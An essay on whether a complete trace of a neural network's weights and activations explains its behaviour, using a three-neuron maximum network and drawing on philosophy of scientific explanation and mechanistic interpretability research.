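# Whether a complete trace of a neural network's computation explains its behaviour

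## What does a complete trace contain, and what does it leave unanswered?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and so are most systems that recognise images. Programmers write the code that trains a network, but not the rules it ends up following. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network, called *weights* or parameters, a little at a time until the outputs are good enough.

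*Interpretability* research tries to understand neural networks after training, and *mechanistic interpretability* does so by studying their internal parts and computations. Unlike biologists and economists, researchers in this field can produce a *complete trace*, an exact record of every weight in a network and every intermediate value it computes on a given input. They still say that they do not understand what the network is doing, and they disagree about why. The trace may be an explanation that is very hard to read, or it may only repeat the behaviour in finer detail.

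### Weights, activations and circuits

Most networks consist of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The intermediate values that a network computes are its *activations*, which, unlike the weights, vary with the input. A *forward pass* is one complete calculation from input to output.

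Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the transformer, the usual design for these models, handles tokens. The model keeps a list of numbers for every token. Each layer adds to these lists in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a second step works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

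A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the colour blue or a tone of praise. Sometimes one neuron represents a feature, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for patterns across many neurons. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to a researcher, carries out a particular task. An *intervention* deliberately changes an internal value to see what changes downstream, and an *ablation* is an intervention that deletes a part. A trace contains numbers without labels for features or circuits, so the claim that certain numbers represent praise is a hypothesis.

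### A network that finds the larger of two numbers

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and three neurons between input and output:

h1 = ReLU(a − b)
h2 = ReLU(b)
h3 = ReLU(−b)

output = h1 + h2 − h3

The network has nine weights, six leading into the neurons and three leading out, and each is 1, −1 or 0. Here are its activations on two inputs.

| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
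| (3, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Both times the output is the larger number. Someone who saw only this table might correctly guess that the network always returns the larger number. They might also guess, wrongly, that h3 is useless, since it is zero in both rows. On the input (−1, −4), the activations are 3, 0 and 4, and the output is −1, which is the larger number. Without h3, the output would be 3.

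What settles the matter is a little algebra, which Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses as a starting point for larger networks. The larger of two numbers satisfies

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

If a is at least as large as b, the ReLU term is a − b, and adding b gives a. If a is smaller, the ReLU term is zero and b remains. Carrying b through the layer takes two neurons, h2 and h3, because a ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number. Together they preserve b, since b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) whatever its sign. The identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b holds for every pair of numbers, not just the two pairs in the traces.

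The weights are part of the trace, so the trace already held everything that the identity requires. Somebody still had to do the algebra.

### How long a real trace is

The three-neuron network fits on an index card. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that a language model's forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, plus a usually small term that depends on the length of the text. The two operations are one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026).

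A model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards. On a text of 1,000 tokens it performs about

2 × 8,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations.

A person reading one operation per second, day and night, would need about 500,000 years to read them all, and about 250 years to read the weights alone at the same rate. This trace covers a single text of perhaps two pages, and the next text produces a new set of activations.

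Even a short trace can be hard to understand. Myrisiotis constructs a network that computes the largest of six numbers, with 17 neurons in one layer and 41 in the next. A reader could go through its activations on a given input in about a minute and confirm that the answer is correct for that input, but would learn very little about why.

The reason is an identity that a computer search found. In it, the six numbers sit at the corners of a hexagon. The larger number of each pair of neighbours gives six "edge maxima", and the larger number of each pair of corners two steps apart gives six more values. The identity combines these twelve values into 39 expressions, adds the absolute values of 21 of them and subtracts the absolute values of the other 18. Adding twice the sum of the edge maxima to the result gives exactly twelve times the largest of the six numbers.

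When checked on examples, this looks like a repeated coincidence, but Myrisiotis's proof shows why it always happens. Myrisiotis rotates the hexagon so that the largest number, M, is at corner 0. The two edges that meet there then have maximum M, and the maximum of each of the other four edges is M minus some gap. Twice the sum of the edge maxima is therefore 12M minus twice the sum of the gaps. Cancelling terms corner by corner shows that the 39 absolute values contribute exactly twice the sum of the gaps, which leaves 12M. Earlier computer-assisted work had already established that two layers suffice for six numbers. Myrisiotis offers the hexagon proof as a structural explanation of that fact, which suggests that a mathematician can want more than a valid proof for all inputs.

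In that case a person designed the network around the identity, but a trained network comes with no such known design. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried and failed to fully understand a 432-weight network from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny test networks, even though a person could read all the weights aloud in about seven minutes.

### Four things a researcher may want

Understanding a network can mean being able to replay a run, explain why it produced one output and not another, predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried, or know how to change its behaviour. A complete trace directly provides only the replay.

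Anyone with the weights and the input can repeat the calculation and check each value against the trace. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's internal operations precisely and comprehensively, which they cannot do with a brain. Replaying a whole chatbot conversation also requires a record of any random choices, because the network supplies only probabilities for the next token and the surrounding software often picks one at random.

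In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) says the question that makes modern networks troublesome is why a system produced "this result rather than another". Given (3, 5), the small network returned 5 because b was larger than a. With the same b, it would have returned 5 for any a up to 5, and a itself for any larger a. The trace lists both the 3 and the 5 among the values that entered the calculation, but it does not show that the 3 made no difference. To find that out, a researcher has to change the 3 and run the network again, or reason from the weights.

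Demichelis cites an image classifier that had learned to associate snowy landscapes with wolves, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. A trace of one misclassified photograph would contain the effect of every pixel, snowy or not. Saying that the snow caused the error is a claim about what the classifier would have done with a different background.

We cannot tell what a neuron's value means from the number alone, and for most neurons in large networks nobody has supplied a meaning. Demichelis goes further and holds that a value such as 0.42 at some neuron deep in a network means nothing. That seems too strong as a general claim, because h1 in the small network has a plain meaning, namely the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it does not.

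*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. It also separates the question of why a model made one particular decision from the question of how it solves a general class of problems. A trace concerns one decision. It includes the weights, which determine the network's output for every other input, but the obvious way to find those outputs is to run the network on each input. There are far too many inputs to run them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

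Sometimes analysing the weights works better than studying a trace. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave an AI model, Astra, a network of about 20 units that runs step after step and contains six counters. The task was to say after exactly how many steps each of the four outputs starts to repeat. That number can exceed 10¹³, but the rules allowed only one run of 1,024 steps, so the activations could not have shown the answer. Astra read the period of each counter from the weights and calculated when the cycles line up. (If one counter repeats every 5 steps and another every 7, the pair repeats every 35.) It solved all 20 versions of the task without running the network.

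So we can use the weights to answer questions about behaviour that a single run leaves open. The counters' structure made this much easier, because we can analyse it with ordinary arithmetic. The same approach may not work on a language model's weights.

**Change.** Flipping the signs of three of the small network's nine weights makes it return the *smaller* number: the two that lead into h1 and the one that leads out of it. The output becomes b − ReLU(b − a), which is 3 on the input (3, 5) and 2 on (7, 2). Anyone who knows the identity can find this change in a minute. The trace shows all nine weights but doesn't indicate which three to change.

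Barez and colleagues warn that in larger networks, researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm by intervention that it matters, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably. The mechanism may be only one of several pathways that produce the same behaviour, and an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

Testing an intervention on too few inputs can also mislead. Deleting h3 from the small network doesn't change the outputs on (3, 5) and (7, 2), so a researcher who tested only those inputs would wrongly conclude that h3 never affects the output.

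### Exact knowledge of the lowest level

The complaint that full information does not bring understanding predates today's language models. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raised it about artificial networks whose every connection, learning rule and training example is known, and asked what understanding them would mean. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understood the code and had all the weights and elementary operations of the trained network, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how the network worked.

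Lillicrap and Kording argued that people need something compact to understand a network. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short list for Go, and they suspected that networks that play it, or that recognise everyday objects, may not have a short description. They wrote this before most of the detailed work on language models, and they left open that somebody might yet find a suitable language for describing such networks. But the feeling they reported has persisted since that work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes neural networks as "structurally transparent" systems whose inner workings people do not understand.

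Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and formal specification from the start. Researchers can also compute its output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. Yet, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "we understand each individual part; however, we do not understand the system". They compare this position to that of a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. They also note that natural scientists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and need observation and experiment to make sense of it.

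Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the gap using three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr. At the *implementation* level, the small network performs certain multiplications, additions and ReLUs. At the *algorithmic* level, it calculates how far a exceeds b, treats a negative result as zero, and adds b. At the *computational* level, it returns the larger number. They hold that researchers know essentially everything about a real network at the implementation level but mostly lack the other two descriptions.

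Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a trace is an explanation of a sort. They call it the "straightforward explanation" and say it amounts to a formal proof that this output follows from this input and these weights. They object that it is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Their objection is about whether the trace helps a reader understand, not whether it is accurate or complete, and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to help a reader understand.

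## Is a full causal record already an explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a trace as an explanation, though usually a poor one. Some philosophers of science have held that explanations consist of facts about causes. Their view suggests a more favourable judgement, because a complete trace includes every step between a network's input and its output.

### Explanations as facts in the world

The philosopher Wesley Salmon defended the *ontic conception*, on which an explanation consists of facts in the world, whether or not anyone grasps them. The rival *epistemic conception* ties explanation to making a phenomenon intelligible to someone. For Salmon, explaining an event means showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates his two kinds of causal explanation with a balloon that expands. An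 *etiological* explanation cites earlier causes, such as a rise in the balloon's temperature. A *constitutive* explanation describes what happens inside the balloon, where the molecules move faster on average and hit the wall harder.

A trace of the three-neuron network on the input (3, 5) serves both purposes, because it lets us follow the output back to the two input numbers and shows what each neuron did on the way. Salmon also wanted an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and the trace has no gaps. Strictly, though, the explanation on Salmon's view is the process in the computer, and the trace is a nearly perfect description of how that process produced this one output.

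In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), Peter Railton asked how scientists can explain something in a sentence if a full explanation needs laws, a derivation of those laws from theory, and all the relevant facts. His account centers on an imagined "ideal text" that contains all of this for a given event. A remark is explanatory to the extent that it would help someone who had not seen the ideal text answer questions about it. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys one central feature of its text. "This lobster is blue because of a random mutation, very rare" conveys more, since it also shows that chance was involved and roughly how small the chance was. A textbook derivation conveys far more than either. Railton saw these as points on a continuum and did not draw a line between explanations and non-explanations.

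"The network returned 5 because b was the larger number" is low on that continuum, and the trace is much higher. But the trace is not quite Railton's ideal text, which also contains the general law that covers the case and a derivation of that law. For the small network, the law is that the output is always the larger number, and the derivation is the algebra. Both follow from the weights, but the trace contains neither.

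David Lewis proposed in 1986 that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. On this view, the trace contains the information, and explaining means selecting from it to answer someone's question. Lewis remarked that an explanation can succeed or fail in the same ways as any attempt to inform people about a large and complicated structure. It can fail, for example, by giving far more information than the person asked for.

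Even as a record of causal history, the trace contains too much. Lewis understood causes in terms of what would have happened otherwise. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) says that Lewis could cite the heating of a balloon to explain why it popped, because the popping depended on the heating. The network's output on (3, 5) did not depend in this way on the value of a being 3. So the 3 is in the trace but arguably not in the output's causal history, and somebody has to separate the causes from the rest of the trace.

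### Parts, activities, organisation and relevance

Philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to say how to do this sorting. They start from the idea that scientists in fields such as biology explain mostly by describing mechanisms. Most new mechanists now define a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

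The small network's parts are three neurons. Their activities are weighting inputs, adding them and applying ReLU. Their organisation is the wiring, which sends a − b to one neuron and b, with opposite signs, to the other two. No single neuron computes the larger number, and the same neurons connected differently would compute something else. The trace includes the weights, so it covers the parts, their activities and their organisation.

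A full causal record does not mark which parts matter. Mechanists call this the problem of *constitutive relevance*, and the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for it called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part of a system belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the system's behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. The neuron h3 passes because deleting it changes some of the network's outputs, and giving the network a negative b instead of a positive one switches h3 on.

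Suppose an engineer now adds a fourth neuron that computes ReLU(b) and connects it to the output with a weight of zero. This neuron responds to the input just as h2 does, but deleting it never changes the output. A complete trace still records its activations with the others. Here the zero weight shows that the neuron has no effect, but in a large network, an idle part may have ordinary-looking connections whose effects cancel out.

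One fault critics have found in Craver's test is that its two manipulations are not independent, as tests of cause and effect normally require, because nobody can change what a whole system does without changing some of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 repair by Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich. They propose that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the system's input and its output, and that the manipulations are only evidence that it does. The fourth neuron fails this test as well, because nothing passes through it to the output.

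Which parts of the trace are relevant also depends on the phenomenon being explained. We can leave out h3 when explaining why the network returned 5 on (3, 5), because h3 is idle on that input, but we need it to explain why the network returns the larger of any two numbers. Mechanists would therefore say that the trace contains the mechanism, but that the mechanism has no boundary until someone specifies the phenomenon to be explained.

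Are these criteria enough to pick out good explanations? Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they are not. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter, a signalling chemical, when it is exposed to some. The textbook explanation describes channels in the cell membrane that open one after another and let charged particles in. Franklin-Hall constructs three bad alternatives that also describe organised parts changing in regular ways:

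- One runs through a harmless side effect, a slight vibration of the membrane, as though it were a link in the chain.
- Another divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The last follows the cell atom by atom. Franklin-Hall calls this a "zooming error".

Mechanists would reject all three, because they say a model should describe real causes, the proper parts and the right level of detail. Franklin-Hall objects that they have not yet said what makes parts proper or a level right.

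The complaint is a strong one for neural networks, because a trace that records every multiplication in a language model looks much like the atom-by-atom description of a cell. Single neurons happen to be a sensible choice of parts in the three-neuron network, but we know this only because we already have the algebra. For a language model, researchers are still trying to work out how to choose the parts.

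### Summaries of data

A mechanist would still rate the trace above a mere record of inputs and outputs. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver separates models that explain from models that only summarise or predict. Ptolemy's system of circles predicted where the planets would appear without explaining why they move. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of certain lines in the light from hydrogen, in ångströms:

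λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

Putting in n = 3 gives about 6,562, which is a red line, and larger whole numbers give the other lines. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light at these wavelengths and not others.

Craver's main case, a subtler one, is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse that travels along the squid's giant nerve fibre. The equations drew partly on established laws of physics and chemistry, and other scientists could use them to derive electrical properties of many kinds of nerve cell in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless insisted that they had not explained the pulse. Craver thinks they were right, because they did not yet know the mechanism in the membrane that made the equations hold.

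Mechanists call a model *phenomenal* if it describes a system's inputs and outputs without describing the relevant causes inside. "The network returns the larger number" is a phenomenal model. It is true of every input, and it is shorter and more useful than any trace, but it can't explain why the network returns the larger number because it only restates that fact. The standard comparison is with a doctor who says that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to cause sleep.

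A sentence that only describes a behaviour can still help to explain other things. Siegel and Craver make this point about the gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law helps to explain why a balloon popped when someone heated it with a hairdryer, but not why gases expand when heated, because that is what it describes. Similarly, if a program uses the small network to choose the higher of two bids, "it returns the larger number" helps to explain why the bid of 5 won, but not how the network finds the larger number.

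Craver prefers mechanisms for a practical reason, which is that they allow people to answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, including if the system itself changed. He cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to push from the side that avoided the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so the trap was on top and harmless, those three went on using the same side. They seem to have learned a rule about sticks and peanuts but nothing about the trap.

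Someone who knows only that the small network returns the larger number is in a similar position if h3 breaks. With the trace, they could work out that the output will be wrong whenever b is negative. The trace is therefore more than a data summary by Craver's standard, because it describes what happens inside the network. It is less clear whether a person could use a trace this way for a network with billions of weights.

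### More detail, or more relevant detail?

If an explanatory model has to describe the inside of a system, it may seem that describing more of the inside always makes the explanation better. Several critics have accused mechanists of believing this. On that view, no explanation could be better than a complete trace.

Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that mechanists are not committed to this view. They argued that a constitutive explanation must include some details of the mechanism, but that adding details improves it only if they are relevant. On their account, which details are relevant depends on a contrast, because we always explain why a system did one thing rather than some specified alternative.

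The small network shows why the contrast matters. Given the input (3, 5), it returned 5 rather than 3 because ReLU turned −2 into zero at h1. Had h1 passed on the −2, the output would have been −2 + 5 = 3. The network returned 5 rather than 7 because neither input was 7. For this second contrast, the value of a matters more than the behaviour of ReLU at −2, since the network would have returned 7 if a had been 7. We can find both answers in the trace, but nothing in it gives us a reason to prefer one over the other.

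Craver and Kaplan also described "Salmon completeness", which requires an explanation to include all the relevant parts, properties, activities and features of organisation, and no irrelevant ones. A trace fails this standard because it would include the fourth neuron, with its useless copy of b, and for most questions much else that makes no difference.

In 2006 Craver conceded that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", and likened it to Railton's ideal text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* raise the question of how to think about an ideal that perhaps nobody should ever realise. Miłkowski (2016) argues in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that, without simplification, a model of a complex system may be as complex as the thing it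 is supposed to explain, a difficulty known as Bonini's paradox. A trace is an extreme case, because it reproduces the whole calculation.

I find it more natural to treat completeness as a relative notion, as the encyclopedia's entry on mechanisms suggests, than as an endpoint.

 

In *Compare and Contrast*, Kohár and Krickel (2020) accept the general line of Craver and Kaplan's reply but argue that it faces three problems and needs repair. They call one of these the Multiplication of Mechanisms Problem. The small network illustrates how mechanisms might multiply. If every contrast has its own mechanism, then the network's nine weights contain one mechanism for returning 5 rather than 3, another for returning 5 rather than 7, and so on without end.

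Kohár and Krickel also raise a "vertical" version of the objection about detail. Even if irrelevant parts are left out, each relevant part has smaller parts of its own. The ReLU in h1 depends on transistors, and the output might have been different if one of them had failed, so it is not obvious why an explanation should stop at the neuron. Kohár and Krickel offer an answer on the mechanists' behalf, but "more relevant detail" does not by itself settle how far down to go.

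### What leaving things out can add

Other philosophers go further and hold that removing detail can improve an explanation, even accurate detail about causes. Hilary Putnam's example is a square peg, one inch on each side, that will not go through a round hole one inch across. Saying that the peg is rigid and too wide at the corners explains this better than describing the position of every molecule in the peg and the board, because the same explanation would apply to a peg made of steel or oak.

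We can change the small network's weights without changing the explanation, much like swapping steel for oak. If we double the two weights that lead into h1 and halve the one that leads out, every output stays the same, but the trace for (7, 2) shows 10 at h1 instead of 5. The two networks have different traces but the same explanation, which is that max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. By Putnam's standard, the trace is like the molecular description, because it makes the reason hard to find among numbers that could have been different.

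Michael Strevens builds an explanation by starting with a detailed causal model that entails the event, then removing or loosening as much as he can while the rest still entails it. The explanation is what remains, because those are the factors that made a difference. To explain why a gas filled a balloon, for example, we can discard the velocities of a billion molecules and keep the temperature. A trace can serve as the starting model. From the trace on (3, 5), we can loosen "a was 3" to "a was at most 5" and still derive the output, but we cannot loosen "b was 5" in the same way.

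Deciding where to stop loosening the premises is harder. The output would also have been 5 if a had been 5 and b smaller, so we could loosen the premises further to "the larger input was 5", which nearly restates the behaviour. Strevens requires the different ways of satisfying a loosened premise to be causally similar, so that an explanation cannot lump together unrelated processes. It isn't clear that this requirement would block the step here, because one case changes gradually into the other as a rises past b.

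James Woodward's idea of *conditional irrelevance* specifies more exactly which details an explanation can leave out. Fine-grained facts are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if, once we fix some coarser facts, further changes to the fine-grained ones make no difference to that outcome. For example, once we fix the temperature and volume of a gas, its pressure doesn't depend on which molecule is moving at which speed.

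In the small network, once h1 and the difference h2 − h3 are fixed, the separate values of h2 and h3 are irrelevant to the output. On (3, 5) they are 5 and 0, but if a researcher changed them to 6 and 1, the output would still be 5. So we lose nothing by replacing the two neurons with one quantity, b. Woodward's test has an advantage over a general preference for brevity because a researcher can check it by intervention. It also gives the trace a clear role as the list of fine-grained facts from which we must derive the coarser ones.

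David Marr's three levels of analysis include the purpose of a computation, which none of these procedures would find in a trace. In *Vision* (1982), Marr used the example of a cash register. How its parts represent numbers and carry digits belongs to the levels of algorithm and implementation. The computational level covers what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds because we want the total to be the same whatever order the goods come in, and we want someone who buys nothing to pay nothing. For the small network, the corresponding fact might be that somebody needed to find the highest bid, which no record of weights and activations contains. Siegel and Craver think Marr's computational level is mainly valuable for specifying precisely what needs explaining, and that the explanation itself comes from the mechanism.

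Darren Bradley disputes the lesson the others draw from such cases. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, he argues that adding information always improves an explanation, and that leaving out a detail sometimes adds information. He divides an explanation into a *base*, which states the particular facts, and a *link*, a conditional that connects them to the outcome. Suppose Bob coughs during a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. The best base is "Bob coughed", since it is more informative than "someone coughed". The best link is "if anyone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which is more informative than the same statement about Bob because it covers more cases.

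A single run provides a base that is as informative as possible, "a was 3 and b was 5", but it supports only a weak link, "if a is 3 and b is 5, the output is 5". A stronger link is "if b is 5 and a is at most 5, the output is 5", and the identity for the maximum is stronger still.

However, Bradley measures information by what a statement entails, and the weights in the trace entail the identity. By this measure, doing the algebra adds no information. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because researchers have statements that entail the answer but have not been able to derive it.

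### Mechanist criteria applied to neural networks

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza applies the procedure that mechanists describe in biology to neural networks. Researchers first break the system into candidate parts and operations (*decomposition*), then work out which part performs which operation (*localisation*). They may then reassemble the parts in a working model (*recomposition*). Rabiza holds that single neurons are often the wrong parts to choose, because each one does simple arithmetic and its contribution to the whole network is hard to see in isolation.

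His best example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and followed the connections between them. Neurons that detect simple striped patterns feed others that detect rough lines, which feed detectors for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors. The trace doesn't label these families, so the researchers had to propose them. They then set out to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch, to test whether they had understood the circuit.

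Rabiza admits that it is not obvious how a neuron in a program can be part of a mechanism. He assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components in the physical hardware. This matters for the small network, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proofs and mathematical necessities among the things that are *not* mechanisms. The trace records the computer's steps on (3, 5), which form a causal process. But it is a theorem that the network gives the larger number for every pair. An explanation of the general behaviour seems to need both the causal process and the theorem.

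Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say that "mechanistic" in the field's name should have its philosophical meaning, with researchers aiming to show how behaviour arises from organised causal interactions among parts. They would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they reject the hope of finding the one true division. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the only real level, and which level matters most depends largely on what the researcher wants to do.

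That offers a partial answer to Franklin-Hall, since a purpose can make one level of detail better than another. But it also means that even a complete trace cannot determine the right parts on its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly conclude that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much finer explanation than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

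Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a formal definition of the field. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the neural network and not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks a token from the network's probabilities.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
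- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes correlations (ice cream sales rise with shark attacks), purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) and bare laws (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated).
- **Falsifiable.** It yields predictions that a test could contradict, as their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), puts it.

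A complete trace appears to meet all four conditions. It describes only the network, the values it records actually occur there, it has no gaps, and anyone can check it by repeating the run. It meets the ontic condition more clearly than most research findings do, because those findings describe features, which can't be observed directly as activations can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They argue that if an explanation in terms of features predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions support it, it would be a miracle if it were not at least roughly true. That argument is stronger when the tests are more varied, since even the false theory that h3 does nothing can pass a few.

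The trace also has perfect *explanatory faithfulness*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term for how closely an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's own, because its steps are the network's steps. An explanation can get every output right without matching those steps. For example, the larger of two numbers a and b is also half of a + b + |a − b|, but this formula is a poor account of the small network because none of its neurons computes |a − b|.

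By this definition, the trace is a valid mechanistic explanation. It is accurate, causally detailed and faithful, so anything it lacks must be something else. The algebra is a less certain case. "The output is the larger number because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b" relies on a general truth, like the explanation of the metal rod. It becomes causal and step-by-step only when someone matches its terms to neurons. Once h1 is matched to ReLU(a − b) and h2 − h3 to b, it also meets the definition, and it covers every pair of numbers in one line.

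## Does an explanation have to be usable by a person?

There may be nobody who can use a trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions do not require an explanation to be usable by a person, although in *Evaluating Explanations* they add that a good explanation helps the listener comprehend the phenomenon. On the ontic conception, an explanation is still an explanation if nobody can follow it, whereas on the epistemic conception a record explains nothing until someone can understand it.

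An old worry about the epistemic conception is that intelligibility is only a feeling. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who did much to found the modern study of scientific explanation, shared it. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), he considered understanding a psychological by-product of science, irrelevant to its philosophy. On that view, Lillicrap and Kording's report that they did not feel they grasped a trained network describes only their own psychology. Later philosophers have answered Hempel by treating understanding as an ability, which other people can test.

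### Two accounts of understanding

De Regt (2015) treats understanding a phenomenon as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the people using it. By his test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

Anyone who knows that the three-neuron network computes ReLU(a − b) + b passes this test. They can predict that if both inputs rise by 10, the output will also rise by 10, because the difference between the inputs stays the same. They can also predict that if a is already the smaller number, lowering it will change nothing. Nobody could make such predictions about other inputs from the activations for (3, 5) alone, and a person with a language model's trace likewise has only the exact calculations.

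A trace that is useless today might become intelligible to researchers with better tools, even if the trace itself stays the same. De Regt thinks that a theory's intelligibility depends on scientists' skills, which change over time. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that his account also gives credit to tools such as data visualisation.

De Regt does not require a theory to be true. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that just-so stories seem able to meet his criteria, which are intelligibility, agreement with observation and internal consistency. The formula "half of a + b + |a − b|" is a small example. A person can reason with it, and it gives the right output every time, but it does not match the steps of the three-neuron network. The trace can be used to distinguish this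 formula from the right one and De Regt's criteria cannot, so intelligibility is no substitute for faithfulness.

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) proposes that one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. For example, someone who remembers that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, does not need to memorise the sequence. Wilkenfeld also describes a fellow student who prepared for a logic exam by memorising an entire proof, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. A seasoned logician remembers much less of the proof but can rebuild it from a few facts and general know-how.

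Wilkenfeld measures the size of a representation using minimum description length, a concept from statistics. This measure adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the description the data still needs given that hypothesis.

By this measure, the activations in a trace are surplus, because anyone with the weights and the input can recompute them. They resemble the memorised proof. The weights, which are the other half of the trace, already greatly compress the network's behaviour. Nine numbers determine the small network's output for every pair of inputs, and 8 billion determine a language model's response to every text it could receive.

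Wilkenfeld requires a person who understands something to possess both a compressed representation of it and a process for unpacking that representation. If compression were enough, anyone with a copy of a network's weights would understand the network deeply. He argues that the mental state we call understanding must be simple enough for a person's mind to hold. Eight billion weights are too many for that. On his account, a record nobody can survey may help someone reach understanding, but they need to do more than store it.

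### Opacity, and three kinds of transparency

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense of opacity, a term he had already used in 2004. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the elements that matter for knowing or justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a machine that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The machine would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which you would struggle to recognise turbulence or temperature.

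A language model's forward pass is essentially opaque to a human being in this sense, even with a complete trace, because reading the trace would take about 500,000 years. Myrisiotis's network for finding the largest of six numbers is a harder case, because a person can read through it. The network is transparent if the relevant elements are the arithmetic steps, but if they include the hexagon identity, it stays opaque until someone explains the identity. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys's definition is too narrow.

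Humphreys had earlier suggested that a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down until a human could examine each step. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is not the obstacle, since even simple calculations run too fast to watch and programmers still understand them afterwards from the code and the logs. A long enough program would take more than a lifetime to examine at any speed a person could follow. Even a reader who finished might still not know how the steps work together, or how much each one contributed.

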